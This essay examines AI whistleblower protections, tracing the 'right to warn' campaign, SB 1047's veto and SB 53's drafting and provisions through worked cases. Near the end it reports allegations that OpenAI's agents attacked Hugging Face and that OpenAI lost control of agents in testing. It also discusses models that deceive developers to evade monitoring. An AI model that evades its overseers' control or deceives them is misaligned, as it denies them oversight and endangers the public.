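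*Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024) was more specific than the letter. Saunders told the senators that for long periods OpenAI had security vulnerabilities that would have let him, or hundreds of other engineers, bypass access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He accused the company of repeatedly putting deployment ahead of rigorous testing. He also said its newest model, o1, could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat, and he feared the company would miss dangerous capabilities in later models.

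The security claim is a good example of what only an insider can contribute. It is one former employee's account, but it is specific enough for an investigator to check.

Saunders asked for insiders to have legal protection and a clear point of contact in government. *Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry* (Luskin, 2024) transcribes an exchange in which he added that employees need to reach someone who understands the problem and can act on it. He wanted the legal protection to cover suspected harm or risk to society as well as suspected violations of law.

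Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher, said she had to work out alone when reporting a problem would count as whistleblowing and when it would breach a non-disclosure agreement. She suggested an agency that employees could call with a hypothetical question before taking any risk. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said a potential whistleblower would not want to guess whether a novel AI danger was enough of a financial issue for the SEC. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, agreed with Toner that existing whistleblower laws might not cover dangerous practices that were legal.

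### From promises to legislation

The letter asked companies for commitments and did not propose a law. Its supporters had several reasons to want one. A company can withdraw a voluntary promise or interpret it narrowly, and an employee who has just been fired may have no way to enforce it. As Bullock and Arnold point out, OpenAI's retreat over its exit agreements left the law unchanged, so other frontier companies could still propose similar terms. Hilton had complained that the public could not tell whether AI companies were keeping their safety commitments, and the same is true of a promise not to retaliate.

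The signatories also wanted some things that no company could provide. OpenAI could set up a better hotline, but it could not create a government office with the expertise to receive reports about AI and the legal authority to act on them.

By August 2024 Saunders and Kokotajlo were backing SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety that included whistleblower protections. In their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024) to Governor Gavin Newsom and the leaders of the state legislature, they argued that the public needed accurate information and could not rely on what companies chose to disclose. They wrote that AI developers had already largely agreed to the bill's requirements in voluntary commitments, and that the main difference was that the law would hold them to those commitments.

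By supporting SB 1047, Saunders and Kokotajlo accepted less than they had asked for in June. The bill protected only disclosures to government officials, and they praised this limit as part of a "careful balance" that protected legitimate intellectual property. It would not have protected an employee who went to the press after the government ignored their warning.

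## How did whistleblower clauses survive the veto of SB 1047 and reach SB 53?

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed its successor, SB 53, exactly one year later. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced both bills, and both included protections for AI whistleblowers. SB 53's protections cover fewer people than SB 1047's would have, mainly because of changes made in the first week of September 2025.

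### What SB 1047 would have protected

SB 1047 mostly set duties for developers, who would have had to write safety protocols, keep the ability to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors. In the version the California Legislature sent to the governor, Section 22607 would have let developers' employees report a breach of those duties to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner. They could also have reported a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law".

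Those last words would have closed the gap in section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower statute, for the engineer with the bioweapon finding.

The bill defined "employee" broadly to include corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who were "involved with assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk. The bill also required developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, open to their own employees and those of their contractors. Developers had to send monthly updates to anyone who made a report and share reports every quarter with officers and directors who were not implicated in them.

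The list of outside recipients left out federal agencies. But either state official could have published a complaint, or a summary of it, if publication served the public interest and confidential or dangerous details were removed first. An employee's warning could therefore have reached the public without the employee talking to a journalist. The National Law Review called the section a notable step towards what the "right to warn" signatories wanted.

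### A veto that did not mention whistleblowers

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, did not mention whistleblowers and objected instead to how the bill chose which models to regulate. It applied only to the largest and most expensive ones, and he thought smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules with a firmer basis in evidence.

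His objection about size barely applied to section 22607. The section would have let employees report a danger from an AI model of any size, as long as their employer had also developed a model big enough for the bill to cover.

Newsom's veto message didn't mention the whistleblower section, so Wiener could bring the clauses back without contradicting the message. The omission doesn't show that Newsom liked the section, since he had to accept or reject the bill as a whole and had no need to list everything he disliked. The clauses also had some support beyond the bill's usual backers, including a joint endorsement from Daniel Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball.

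### SB 53 starts as a whistleblower bill

When Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, it was a single sentence declaring that the legislature intended to pass legislation on frontier AI. On 27 February he replaced that sentence with a chapter of whistleblower protections and a proposal for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups that he had also included in SB 1047. He left out the safety duties, the audits and the new state board that SB 1047 would have created. An amendment on 27 March changed only the plans for CalCompute.

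The February text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protected employees who reported that a developer's activities posed a "critical risk", meaning a material risk, and one that people could foresee, that over 100 people would die or suffer serious injuries, or that damage would exceed $1 billion. It also protected employees who reported that the developer had made false or misleading statements about how it managed such risks. Employees could now report to federal authorities or to a colleague with the power to investigate, as well as to the attorney general.

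The draft also made retaliation easier to prove. Employees would only have to show that their report had probably contributed to the punishment. The developer would then need "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action anyway.

Wiener's staff seem to have copied parts of the early drafts of SB 53 from SB 1047 in a hurry. The definition of "employee" still referred to "covered models", a term SB 53 did not define. The drafts also defined a contractor as a firm and its responsible managing officer, plus any managers whom the Labor Commissioner had found responsible for wilful violations. Read literally, that might not have included a freelancer hired to test a model. It is therefore uncertain how well the early drafts would have protected contractors, though they are often described as doing so.

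The bill met little resistance that spring. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 8 April, listed 16 supporters and no opponents. The advocacy groups Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. In a joint letter with other supporters, they repeated the argument that dangerous conduct at an AI company might be legal. They added that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal reporting processes, so the bill's provision on them would only turn existing practice into law. The full Senate passed the bill 37–0.

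### The Working Group's advice

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend how California should regulate frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley led the group. Their draft report included a section on whistleblowers. Bullock and Arnold sent in three corrections on 8 April.

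The most important of these concerned company policies. The draft recognised that risky conduct might break no law, but seemed to suggest protecting people who reported such conduct only if it broke the company's own rules. Bullock and Arnold pointed out that this would discourage companies from adopting strict rules, since a company with no safety policy would have nothing for its employees to report. They recommended instead protecting employees who reasonably believed there was a "substantial and specific danger", the test used in the federal Whistleblower Protection Act.

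They also noted that the draft had overlooked section 1102.5, which already protected reports of law-breaking, so a new AI statute that protected only those reports would add little. Finally, they wanted the state to set up a secure hotline or office for AI disclosures, with procedures for acting on them. Otherwise, they warned, officials might ignore important information because nobody was responsible for it.

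In its final report of June 2025, the group still gave the example of a company that releases an AI model without following its own safety policy, but it did not make a breach of policy a condition of protection. It wrote that policymakers "may consider protections that cover a broader range of activities", and cited good-faith reporting of cybersecurity risks as a model. According to the San Francisco Public Press, the group also favoured protecting contractors and third parties.

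This helped Senator Scott Wiener, though "may consider" is weaker than a recommendation to pass his clauses. *What They Are Saying*, a press release from his office that September, presented the bill as enacting the group's recommendations. Secure AI Project was more careful, writing that the report did not endorse any specific legislation.

SB 53 did not create the specialist office that Bullock and Arnold wanted. Its drafts let employees use the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline, which handles calls about every kind of business. The state's Department of Justice estimated that its work under the whole bill would require eight attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, as well as outside consultants, and cost about $2 million a year.

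### The protections grow in July

On 8 July, three weeks after the final report, Wiener added transparency duties to SB 53. Large developers would have to publish their safety protocols, report on the risks of each new model, and tell the state about serious incidents.

These duties also gave employees more to report. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a hearing on 16 July, describes a bill that protected reports of any breach of the transparency rules, whereas the February text had covered only misleading statements about critical risk. Employees could take a concern to their own manager. Developers could not sign contracts that stopped employees from making protected disclosures or outside firms from reporting catastrophic risks they found while assessing a model. At the hearing stage, Wiener also agreed to lower the threshold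 for catastrophic risk from 100 people to 50.

The transparency duties also gave employees protection outside the whistleblower chapter. As the Institute for Law & AI points out, a company that fails to meet a binding duty has broken the law, so existing protections for reporting violations apply. This became more important in September, when the new chapter stopped covering most employees.

### The cuts of September

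The 2 September version of SB 53 still protected "employees and contractors of large developers", according to the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an Assembly floor analysis. Three days later, the bill protected only "covered employees", those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents.

Most of that phrase came from SB 1047, which used it to limit which contractors and advisers counted as employees. Ordinary employees did not need any connection to safety work. The September amendment dropped the contractors and advisers and applied the limit to ordinary employees instead. It also changed "involved with" to "responsible for", which is probably harder to satisfy. An engineer who finds a dangerous result while working on something else is in some sense involved with the risk, but may not be responsible for assessing it.

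| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53, February 2025 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, 5 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees, officers, and contractors and advisers working on risk | The same groups | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| What danger | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | Critical risk (over 100 people or $1 billion) | Catastrophic risk (over 50 people or $1 billion) | "Specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk |
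| What misconduct | Breach of the bill's safety duties | Misleading statements about critical risk | Breach of the transparency duties | Breach of the transparency duties |
| Outside recipients | Attorney general, Labor Commissioner | Attorney general, federal authorities | Attorney general, federal authorities | Attorney general, federal authorities |

The wording about danger also became stricter. The July version required an employee to have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a catastrophic risk. The final text, reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. This looks like the federal test that Bullock and Arnold had recommended, but they had proposed it as the whole test, while the legislature added it to a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or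 $1 billion in damage.

SB 53 protects covered employees who report a danger that has not yet harmed anyone. The San Francisco Public Press misread the law when it reported that employees would mostly have protection only after someone had died or been injured. Actual death or injury is part of the definition of several critical safety incidents, which developers must report to the state.

One change, however, broadened the protections. The July text covered people at "large developers", which by 2 September meant companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The 5 September version extended the ban on retaliation to every frontier developer, but only large ones had to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

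Overall, though, outsiders lost a good deal. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its September analysis that the bill no longer protected third parties such as red-teamers and auditors. The late amendments also removed the independent audits that would have been required from 2030. Without mandatory audits, the state would depend more on people with firsthand knowledge of the models, but the bill now protected fewer of them.

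### Who asked for the changes

The committee listed the removal of contractors among several changes made "to address opposition concerns" but did not say whose concerns they were. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the amendments came out of discussions with the governor's office, tech companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener said he could not remember many of the details. His office declined to give reporters any names, and the Senate Rules Committee released letters to other committees but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff.

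Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. Gandhi thought this was a fair concern, and that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly against their employers.

The argument about company secrets is weaker than it sounds, because SB 53 never protected anyone who went to the press, and the July amendments had already exempted employees' reports to the attorney general from public records requests. Secrets were fairly safe even if every employee could report. Gandhi's worry about misuse is stronger, because an employee who expects to lose their job might make a report to claim retaliation later. But the requirement of reasonable cause already excluded baseless reports, and section 1102.5 protects every employee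 in California on similar terms.

The available evidence shows that companies wanted narrower protections and that the legislature narrowed them, but not which company or official proposed the words "covered employee".

Three trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, objected in writing to the whistleblower clauses even after the cuts. They complained that SB 53 rewrote the law "for just one industry" and argued that existing statutes already covered AI safety. They also said that tying protection to illegal acts gave everyone a clear standard, while people in research may reasonably disagree about what counts as a danger.

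That last point has some force, since two competent engineers could look at the same test result and disagree about whether it showed a substantial danger. But the groups were wrong about existing law. They cited the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law about financial misconduct, as protecting people who report dangers to public health or safety. The clear line they wanted would also have left the gap in section 1102.5 open.

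Anthropic, by contrast, supported the bill. In its letter to the committee, it listed "clear whistleblower protections" among the bill's requirements and said these would formalise what many frontier companies already did. Mebust said Anthropic had provided "technical assistance" before it announced its support, but did not say on which clauses.

Some groups that had backed the early drafts were unhappy with the result. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, which supports tech whistleblowers, called the narrower scope "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said her group had wanted broad, standard protections, but that the legislature had "winnowed" them down to certain people in certain parts of a company. The committee still listed both groups as supporters in September, but warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

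Legislators had very little time to consider the amendments of 5 September. At a hearing on 11 September, committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan explained that the Assembly had sent the bill back to committee because the changes were so extensive, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). She allowed each side two witnesses, with two minutes each. The Assembly passed the bill 59–7 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and the Senate, which had unanimously approved the spring version, accepted the changes 29–8. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

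## What does SB 53 protect, and what does it leave out?

SB 53's whistleblower protections took effect on 1 January 2026 as sections 1107, 1107.1 and 1107.2 of the California Labor Code. The enacted text (California Legislature, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models*, 2025) is short, but several summaries by lawyers and journalists get important details wrong.

### Two tiers of protection

Section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower statute, protects any employee of an AI company who reports a breach of law, now including breaches of SB 53. Only covered employees, those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", are also protected when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law.

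| | Any employee (section 1102.5) | Covered employee (section 1107.1) |
|---|---|---|
| What they may report | A violation of any law, including SB 53 | A danger from a catastrophic risk, even a legal one, or a violation of SB 53's transparency duties |
| Recipients outside the company | Any government or law enforcement agency | The attorney general or a federal authority |
| Recipients inside the company | A manager with authority over them, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem | The same, except that the colleague must also be a covered employee |
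| Disclosure to the press | No protection | No protection |

Covered employees keep their rights under section 1102.5, so they can rely on both columns.

The first tier matters because of SB 53's transparency duties. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework, its plan for managing catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI points out that employees can, for the first time, safely tell the government that their company's public account of its framework is wrong.

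### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The second tier depends on a long definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
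- carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Commentators often misstate SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The Institute for Law & AI's summary gives it as fifty deaths, and Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* gives it as the injury or death of "50 or more people". Leaving out injuries makes the threshold look harder to meet than it is. The Institute complains that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, which is true if nobody else is hurt. But a chemical attack that killed 49 people would very likely seriously injure at least two others, which would put it over the threshold.

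SB 53's threshold is still high. The Institute notes that New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (San Francisco Public Press, 2025), Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to prove in advance how much damage a risk would cause.

An employee doesn't have to prove that a danger meets SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk. Section 1107.1 requires only "reasonable cause to believe" that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Someone with good evidence that a model can help a novice make a contagious pathogen clearly has reason to think that more than 50 people could be hurt. The threshold is a bigger obstacle for cyberattacks, where the damage might be $10 million or $10 billion and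 even an expert may be unable to tell which, so an employee who is quite sure of the danger may still not know whether the law protects them.

The rest of the definition also has gaps. If a model contributed to hundreds of deaths one at a time, they might not count as a single incident. Apart from weapons, the definition mostly covers models that act without human oversight. The Institute observes that a cyberattack directed by a human falls outside it, however large. This is perhaps the worst omission, since a criminal with a very capable model could do as much damage as a model acting alone.

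SB 53 excludes three kinds of risk: information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and lawful activity of the federal government. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects to the third exclusion, noting that the atomic tests in Nevada were lawful federal activity yet harmed people's health for decades. The exclusion may reflect a state's limited power over federal agencies. But SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so staff on military projects may have less protection than they expect.

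Section 1107.2 adds that a fall in the value of equity does not count as damage to property. This seems to mean that a crash in share prices can't count toward the $1 billion in property damage that would make a risk catastrophic. These sections of the Labor Code refer to damaged or lost property only when they define catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents. The San Francisco Public Press instead took the clause to mean that whistleblowers cannot recover losses on their own shares.

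The definition is broad in one respect, because it covers any foundation model (a general-purpose AI model) made by a frontier developer. A danger from one of the developer's smaller models can therefore count too.

### A safety evaluator and a product engineer

Suppose an evaluator on a frontier developer's safety team finds that a new model gives novices expert-level help in making a biological weapon, and the company plans to release it anyway. The evaluator calls the attorney general's whistleblower hotline, which section 1107.1 allows covered employees to use.

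The law protects this call. Assessing such risks is the evaluator's job, weapons are on the list, and the attorney general is a permitted recipient. The call is protected even though the release is legal, and even if the evaluator turns out to be wrong. The company's best argument would probably be that the law excludes public information and the model only repeated what was already in textbooks. The evaluator could reply that the model can also diagnose a failed experiment, which a textbook can't do.

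Suppose instead that an engineer who builds a shopping app on top of the model notices the same result. The engineer's job doesn't involve weapons risk, so they are probably not a covered employee. If the company has broken no law, section 1102.5 doesn't protect them either. In that case, the company could fire the engineer for reporting the same evidence to the same hotline.

Many employees fall somewhere between these two. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the phrase probably covers most people whose work relates to AI safety in some way. It could include everyone in information security, because unauthorized access to a model's weights that causes a loss of property is a critical safety incident. On a narrow reading, it might include only the safety team members who deal with catastrophic risk. Courts must interpret SB 53 liberally, which favours the broad reading, but an employee has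 to decide whether to call before any court has ruled.

The company's own notices might help a little in showing who is covered. A frontier developer must tell covered employees about their rights, either by displaying a notice at work or by sending each of them a written notice every year and making sure they acknowledge it. An employee who had acknowledged a written notice would have some evidence that the company regarded them as covered, though a displayed notice wouldn't settle the question.

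Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, called protecting reports of unsafe practices that may be legal "a very bold new step". The San Francisco Public Press replied that federal laws for aviation, cars and railroads have protected such reports for years, whether they come from employees or contractors. The Institute defends SB 53's narrower coverage by suggesting that people responsible for the risk are best placed to judge it, so their reports will be better informed.

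That is a good reason for the attorney general to give more weight to the evaluator's call, but a much weaker reason to let the company fire the engineer, who might know enough from a clear test result.

The engineer can work around this problem by taking the evidence to the evaluator, but the warning then depends on the evaluator being willing to report it. Nothing in section 1107.1 clearly protects the engineer for having that conversation.

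### The engineer reports a broken promise

The engineer is much better protected if the company has broken its own published framework. Suppose the company promised in its framework to test for biological weapons risks before every major release, and the engineer learns that it skipped the test to meet a launch date. A large frontier developer is legally required to follow its framework, so skipping the test breaks the law, and section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports it. Section 1107.1 confirms that the new rules do not reduce this right.

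An employee who reports a violation of the law may go to any government agency, including the Office of Emergency Services. An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law is protected only if the report goes to the attorney general, a federal authority or the right people inside the company. That list leaves out the Office of Emergency Services, even though it receives the companies' own incident reports.

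SB 53 protects an engineer who reports a skipped test without requiring the engineer to show that the model is dangerous, so the report is protected even if the model is harmless. The law does not protect an engineer who reports a real weapons danger at a company that ran all its tests.

This makes the wording of the frameworks important. SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework must address, such as how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but the company chooses what to say about each. Employees have a definite violation to report if the company skips a test it promised to run, but very little to report if it promised only to "consider appropriate testing." Companies therefore have a reason to keep their frameworks vague, much as Bullock and Arnold warned. SB 53 avoids this problem for covered employees by letting them report the danger itself, but the problem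 remains for everyone else.

At a frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less, the engineer could not report that the company broke its framework, because the law doesn't require the company to have one. A false statement about catastrophic risk or a concealed incident would still violate the law.

### The contractor

The third person is a freelance red-teamer the company hired for six weeks to attack the model. This person may know more about the weapons danger than any employee. Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 protects contractors.

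The Institute for Law & AI thinks that a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract could still claim to be effectively an employee. Greenberg Traurig, which advises employers, notes that California defines "employee" broadly and can hold two companies jointly liable as employers. It suggests that AI developers check that their contractors' agreements also comply. That is sensible advice for a cautious company, but someone who freelanced for six weeks would have a weak claim to be an employee.

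Section 1102.5 probably stops an evaluation firm from punishing its own employees for reporting a violation of law, but it does not stop the developer from cancelling the firm's contract. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, point out that a non-disclosure agreement can bar outside evaluators from telling a regulator, or even the developer's own board, that the developer is ignoring their findings. They consider these evaluators best placed to oversee the models because evaluators have fewer conflicting incentives than the developer.

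There is no good reply to this criticism on the merits. The concern about trade secrets applies to contractors, but a contractor's confidential report to the attorney general exposes no more of the company's secrets than an employee's would.

### The covered employee who calls a newspaper

Finally, suppose the evaluator calls a newspaper instead of the attorney general. The evaluator is a covered employee reporting a real danger, but a newspaper is not a permitted recipient, so the company may fire them and enforce their confidentiality agreement. The Institute notes that the law contains no explicit exception even for imminent danger.

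The case is more complicated if the evaluator went to the press only after calling the hotline and hearing nothing for three months, because SB 53 protects the hotline report but not the disclosure to the press. If the company fires the evaluator, it will blame the leak, which may be the real reason. OpenAI gave a similar reason when it fired three employees in October 2026. It said they had mishandled sensitive information, and they replied that it was punishing them for being outspoken about safety (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

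The "right to warn" letter called for protecting people who go public after other routes have failed. SB 53 does not protect them, and it sets no deadline for the attorney general to respond to a report. If a government office does not respond, the whistleblower's only protected next step is to report to another government office.

It is unclear which offices qualify to receive protected reports. Luskin asks whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the country's, and whether a member of Congress is a "federal authority". The first question hardly matters, because the hotline belongs to California's attorney general and the US attorney general is surely a federal authority. The question about Congress matters more, since Saunders and others took their concerns to a Senate hearing. The Institute also doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress.

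### Reporting inside the company

SB 53 keeps much of the anonymous internal reporting channel proposed in SB 1047, but only large frontier developers have to provide one, and only for covered employees. The person reporting still gets monthly updates, and officers and directors still see the reports at least once a quarter.

The monthly updates to employees and quarterly reports to the board are useful. A manager can't hide a complaint from the board indefinitely, and an employee who keeps getting empty updates knows it may be time to contact the attorney general. Employees don't have to use the internal channel first. But three months is a long time in AI development, and a company could release a model before its directors read the warning about it.

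If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person, but the statute doesn't forbid the company from doing so.

SB 53 also sets a higher standard for protection from retaliation than for using the anonymous channel. An employee may use the channel in "good faith", meaning that they honestly believe there is a danger. Protection from retaliation requires "reasonable cause", meaning that the evidence must also support the belief. An evaluator with an honest hunch based on one strange test result may therefore use the channel properly but have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company works out who they are and fires them. The Institute for Law & AI, which pointed out this mismatch, adds that companies can probably identify many anonymous reporters and that the law doesn't explicitly stop them from trying. On a team of six, the subject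 of a report may be enough to reveal who wrote it.

The Institute also wants a clearer idea of what makes an internal process "reasonable", the only general standard the law sets. A company might have the process run by its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company.

SB 53's confidentiality protections for external reports also have weaknesses. The law keeps these reports out of public records and forbids the attorney general to compromise a covered employee's confidentiality in the annual report. But the attorney general may forward individual reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so, the office must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, a list that omits the risk of exposing the employee.

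### What a fired employee can win

Covered employees can sue if the company punishes them for a protected disclosure. The National Law Review contrasts this right with SB 53's transparency duties, which private individuals cannot enforce.

The rules of proof favour the employee, as they did in the early drafts. Once the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the company's decision, the company needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision anyway. If it says it fired the evaluator for poor work, a critical appraisal written the week after the hotline call is unlikely to be enough. According to the Institute, California's existing law shifts the burden in the same way for the engineer who reports a violation.

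The employee can also ask for an injunction, a court order that could require the company to take them back while the case continues. They need only show reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The judge must consider whether refusing the order would make other covered employees afraid to speak, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. Since retaliation cases can take years, an injunction may be the most valuable remedy in the act. The company may still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct.

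If the employee wins, the court may order the company to pay their legal fees. Lawyers disagree about what else the employee can get. Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025) describes the relief as limited to injunctions and legal fees. Greenberg Traurig tells employers that covered employees may pursue damages for any harm they suffer. Luskin complains that the statute does not specify back pay, compensation or punitive damages, and expects years of litigation over them.

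Greenberg Traurig's reading seems better, because Section 1107.1 makes its remedies cumulative with those under all other California laws, which is hard to reconcile with a strict limit. Luskin adds that an employee could also bring a common-law claim for dismissal that violates public policy, and SB 53 now supplies the rule on AI that such a claim used to lack. But the product engineer whose concern is a danger that breaks no law would find such a claim hard to win, because the legislature deliberately left these employees out.

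SB 53 sets no penalty for retaliation. The penalty commentators quote, up to $10,000, comes from section 1102.5, and it is less clear that it applies when a covered employee has reported only a danger that breaks no law. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $10,000 is 0.002% of that revenue. The act's own penalties, up to $1 million, are for transparency failures, such as a developer concealing an incident or failing to follow its own safety framework. A large developer could owe a hundred times as much for concealing an incident as for firing the employee who reported it.

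The Institute accepts that a lawsuit could deter a company that would ignore the fine. AI researchers earn so much that their lost pay and equity could run to millions of dollars. The deterrent depends on the case reaching court and the court awarding damages. Luskin notes that SB 53 permits arbitration agreements, so a company may be able to send the dispute to a private arbitrator.

SB 53 also protects only the employee who reports. The Institute points out that Bay Area couples often both work in AI, and the law does not protect the whistleblower's spouse.

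### Would OpenAI's 2024 exit agreement be legal now?

Section 1107.1 forbids a frontier developer to make or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure. It also forbids contracts that prevent such an employee from reporting ordinary violations of law under section 1102.5. OpenAI's old exit agreement is a good case for testing how both prohibitions apply.

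The OpenAI agreement banned "disparaging" statements calculated to harm the company's reputation, with no exception for statements to government officials. A letter telling the attorney general that OpenAI was about to release a dangerous model could easily count as disparaging. To the extent that the clause would prevent such a protected disclosure, OpenAI could not lawfully put it in a covered employee's contract today.

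OpenAI could fix this by adding one sentence that exempts reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and the permitted people inside the company. SB 53 doesn't protect criticism of OpenAI in a newspaper, a blog post or a conversation with friends, so the company could keep its lifelong ban on that. The same sentence would also fix the secrecy clause, because former staff could then show the agreement to the attorney general, though still not to journalists such as Kelsey Piper.

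It is harder to judge whether SB 53 protects vested equity. The San Francisco Public Press objects that the law "says nothing about the equity clawbacks" that Saunders described to the Senate. The statute doesn't list specific punishments, but if a company cancelled a covered employee's equity for calling the attorney general, a court would probably consider that retaliation. But OpenAI threatened people who refused to sign, most of whom had reported nothing, and the ban on retaliation applies only to those who have made a disclosure.

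SB 53 may not protect people who have already left a company. Section 1107 defines a covered employee as "an employee" and doesn't mention former ones, yet OpenAI gave people up to 60 days after leaving to sign its exit agreement. A court that interpreted the act liberally might well include former employees, since an exit agreement is the obvious place for a company to put a clause limiting what people can say. The legislature could have removed the doubt by adding "former employees" to the definition.

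SB 53 would therefore have stopped OpenAI from imposing complete silence on its safety staff, but OpenAI could still have paid or pressured them not to speak publicly. The new ban would have protected an engineer outside safety work even less, because it covers only contracts that bind covered employees.

### California's first year

The protections took effect in January 2026, before the state was fully ready to receive reports. The lawyers Gray and Noveroske told companies that the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) had no official reporting system yet and was offering contact details in the meantime. The office has since opened an online portal. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* invites reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public, and summaries from developers of the risks from models they use internally. The attorney general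 is still the right recipient for a covered employee's warning about a future danger.

The government's lack of AI expertise was a serious weakness at the start. Ganz and Koch cite a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded, in which every respondent from a frontier company was either not very confident or not at all confident that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. The unanimous result is striking, even though Ganz and Koch don't give the number of respondents and people who answer such a survey are probably more worried than their colleagues. The attorney general's office had by then announced that it was hiring an AI expert, but one expert could not do much with several difficult reports at once.

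Ganz and Koch's broader complaint was that SB 53 makes employees responsible for warnings that companies should have to give. A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, but it doesn't have to alert the state to a specific danger from a model it has released until an incident occurs. They hoped the Office of Emergency Services would use its powers to demand more detailed assessments, but the statute does not appear to give it such a power. It lets the office set up reporting systems and accept equivalent federal rules.

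After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation, and he served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. He also continues to monitor the industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), which also describes the investigation and subpoena. He told a business conference in September that scrutiny of OpenAI and Anthropic was "a top priority for our office", as Cheng (2026) reported in *Rob Bonta*.

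California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes a complaint under the state's Unfair Competition Law, including a request that the court end a public nuisance, and does not mention a claim under SB 53. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

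One of the Institute's main criticisms, made early in 2026, was that the attorney general had no clear mandate to intervene when a whistleblower reported a danger but the company had broken no law. In the suit, Bonta is using a nuisance claim to try to act against the danger itself. A call like the evaluator's could lead to a court order if the claim succeeds, but the Institute's criticism will look stronger if it fails.

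According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Many of these were probably not critical safety incidents under SB 53, which counts loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can count even if no one is hurt, but only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. An employee who knew about the undisclosed incidents could have reported them as a violation only if OpenAI's failure to disclose them violated its framework or made its public statements misleading.

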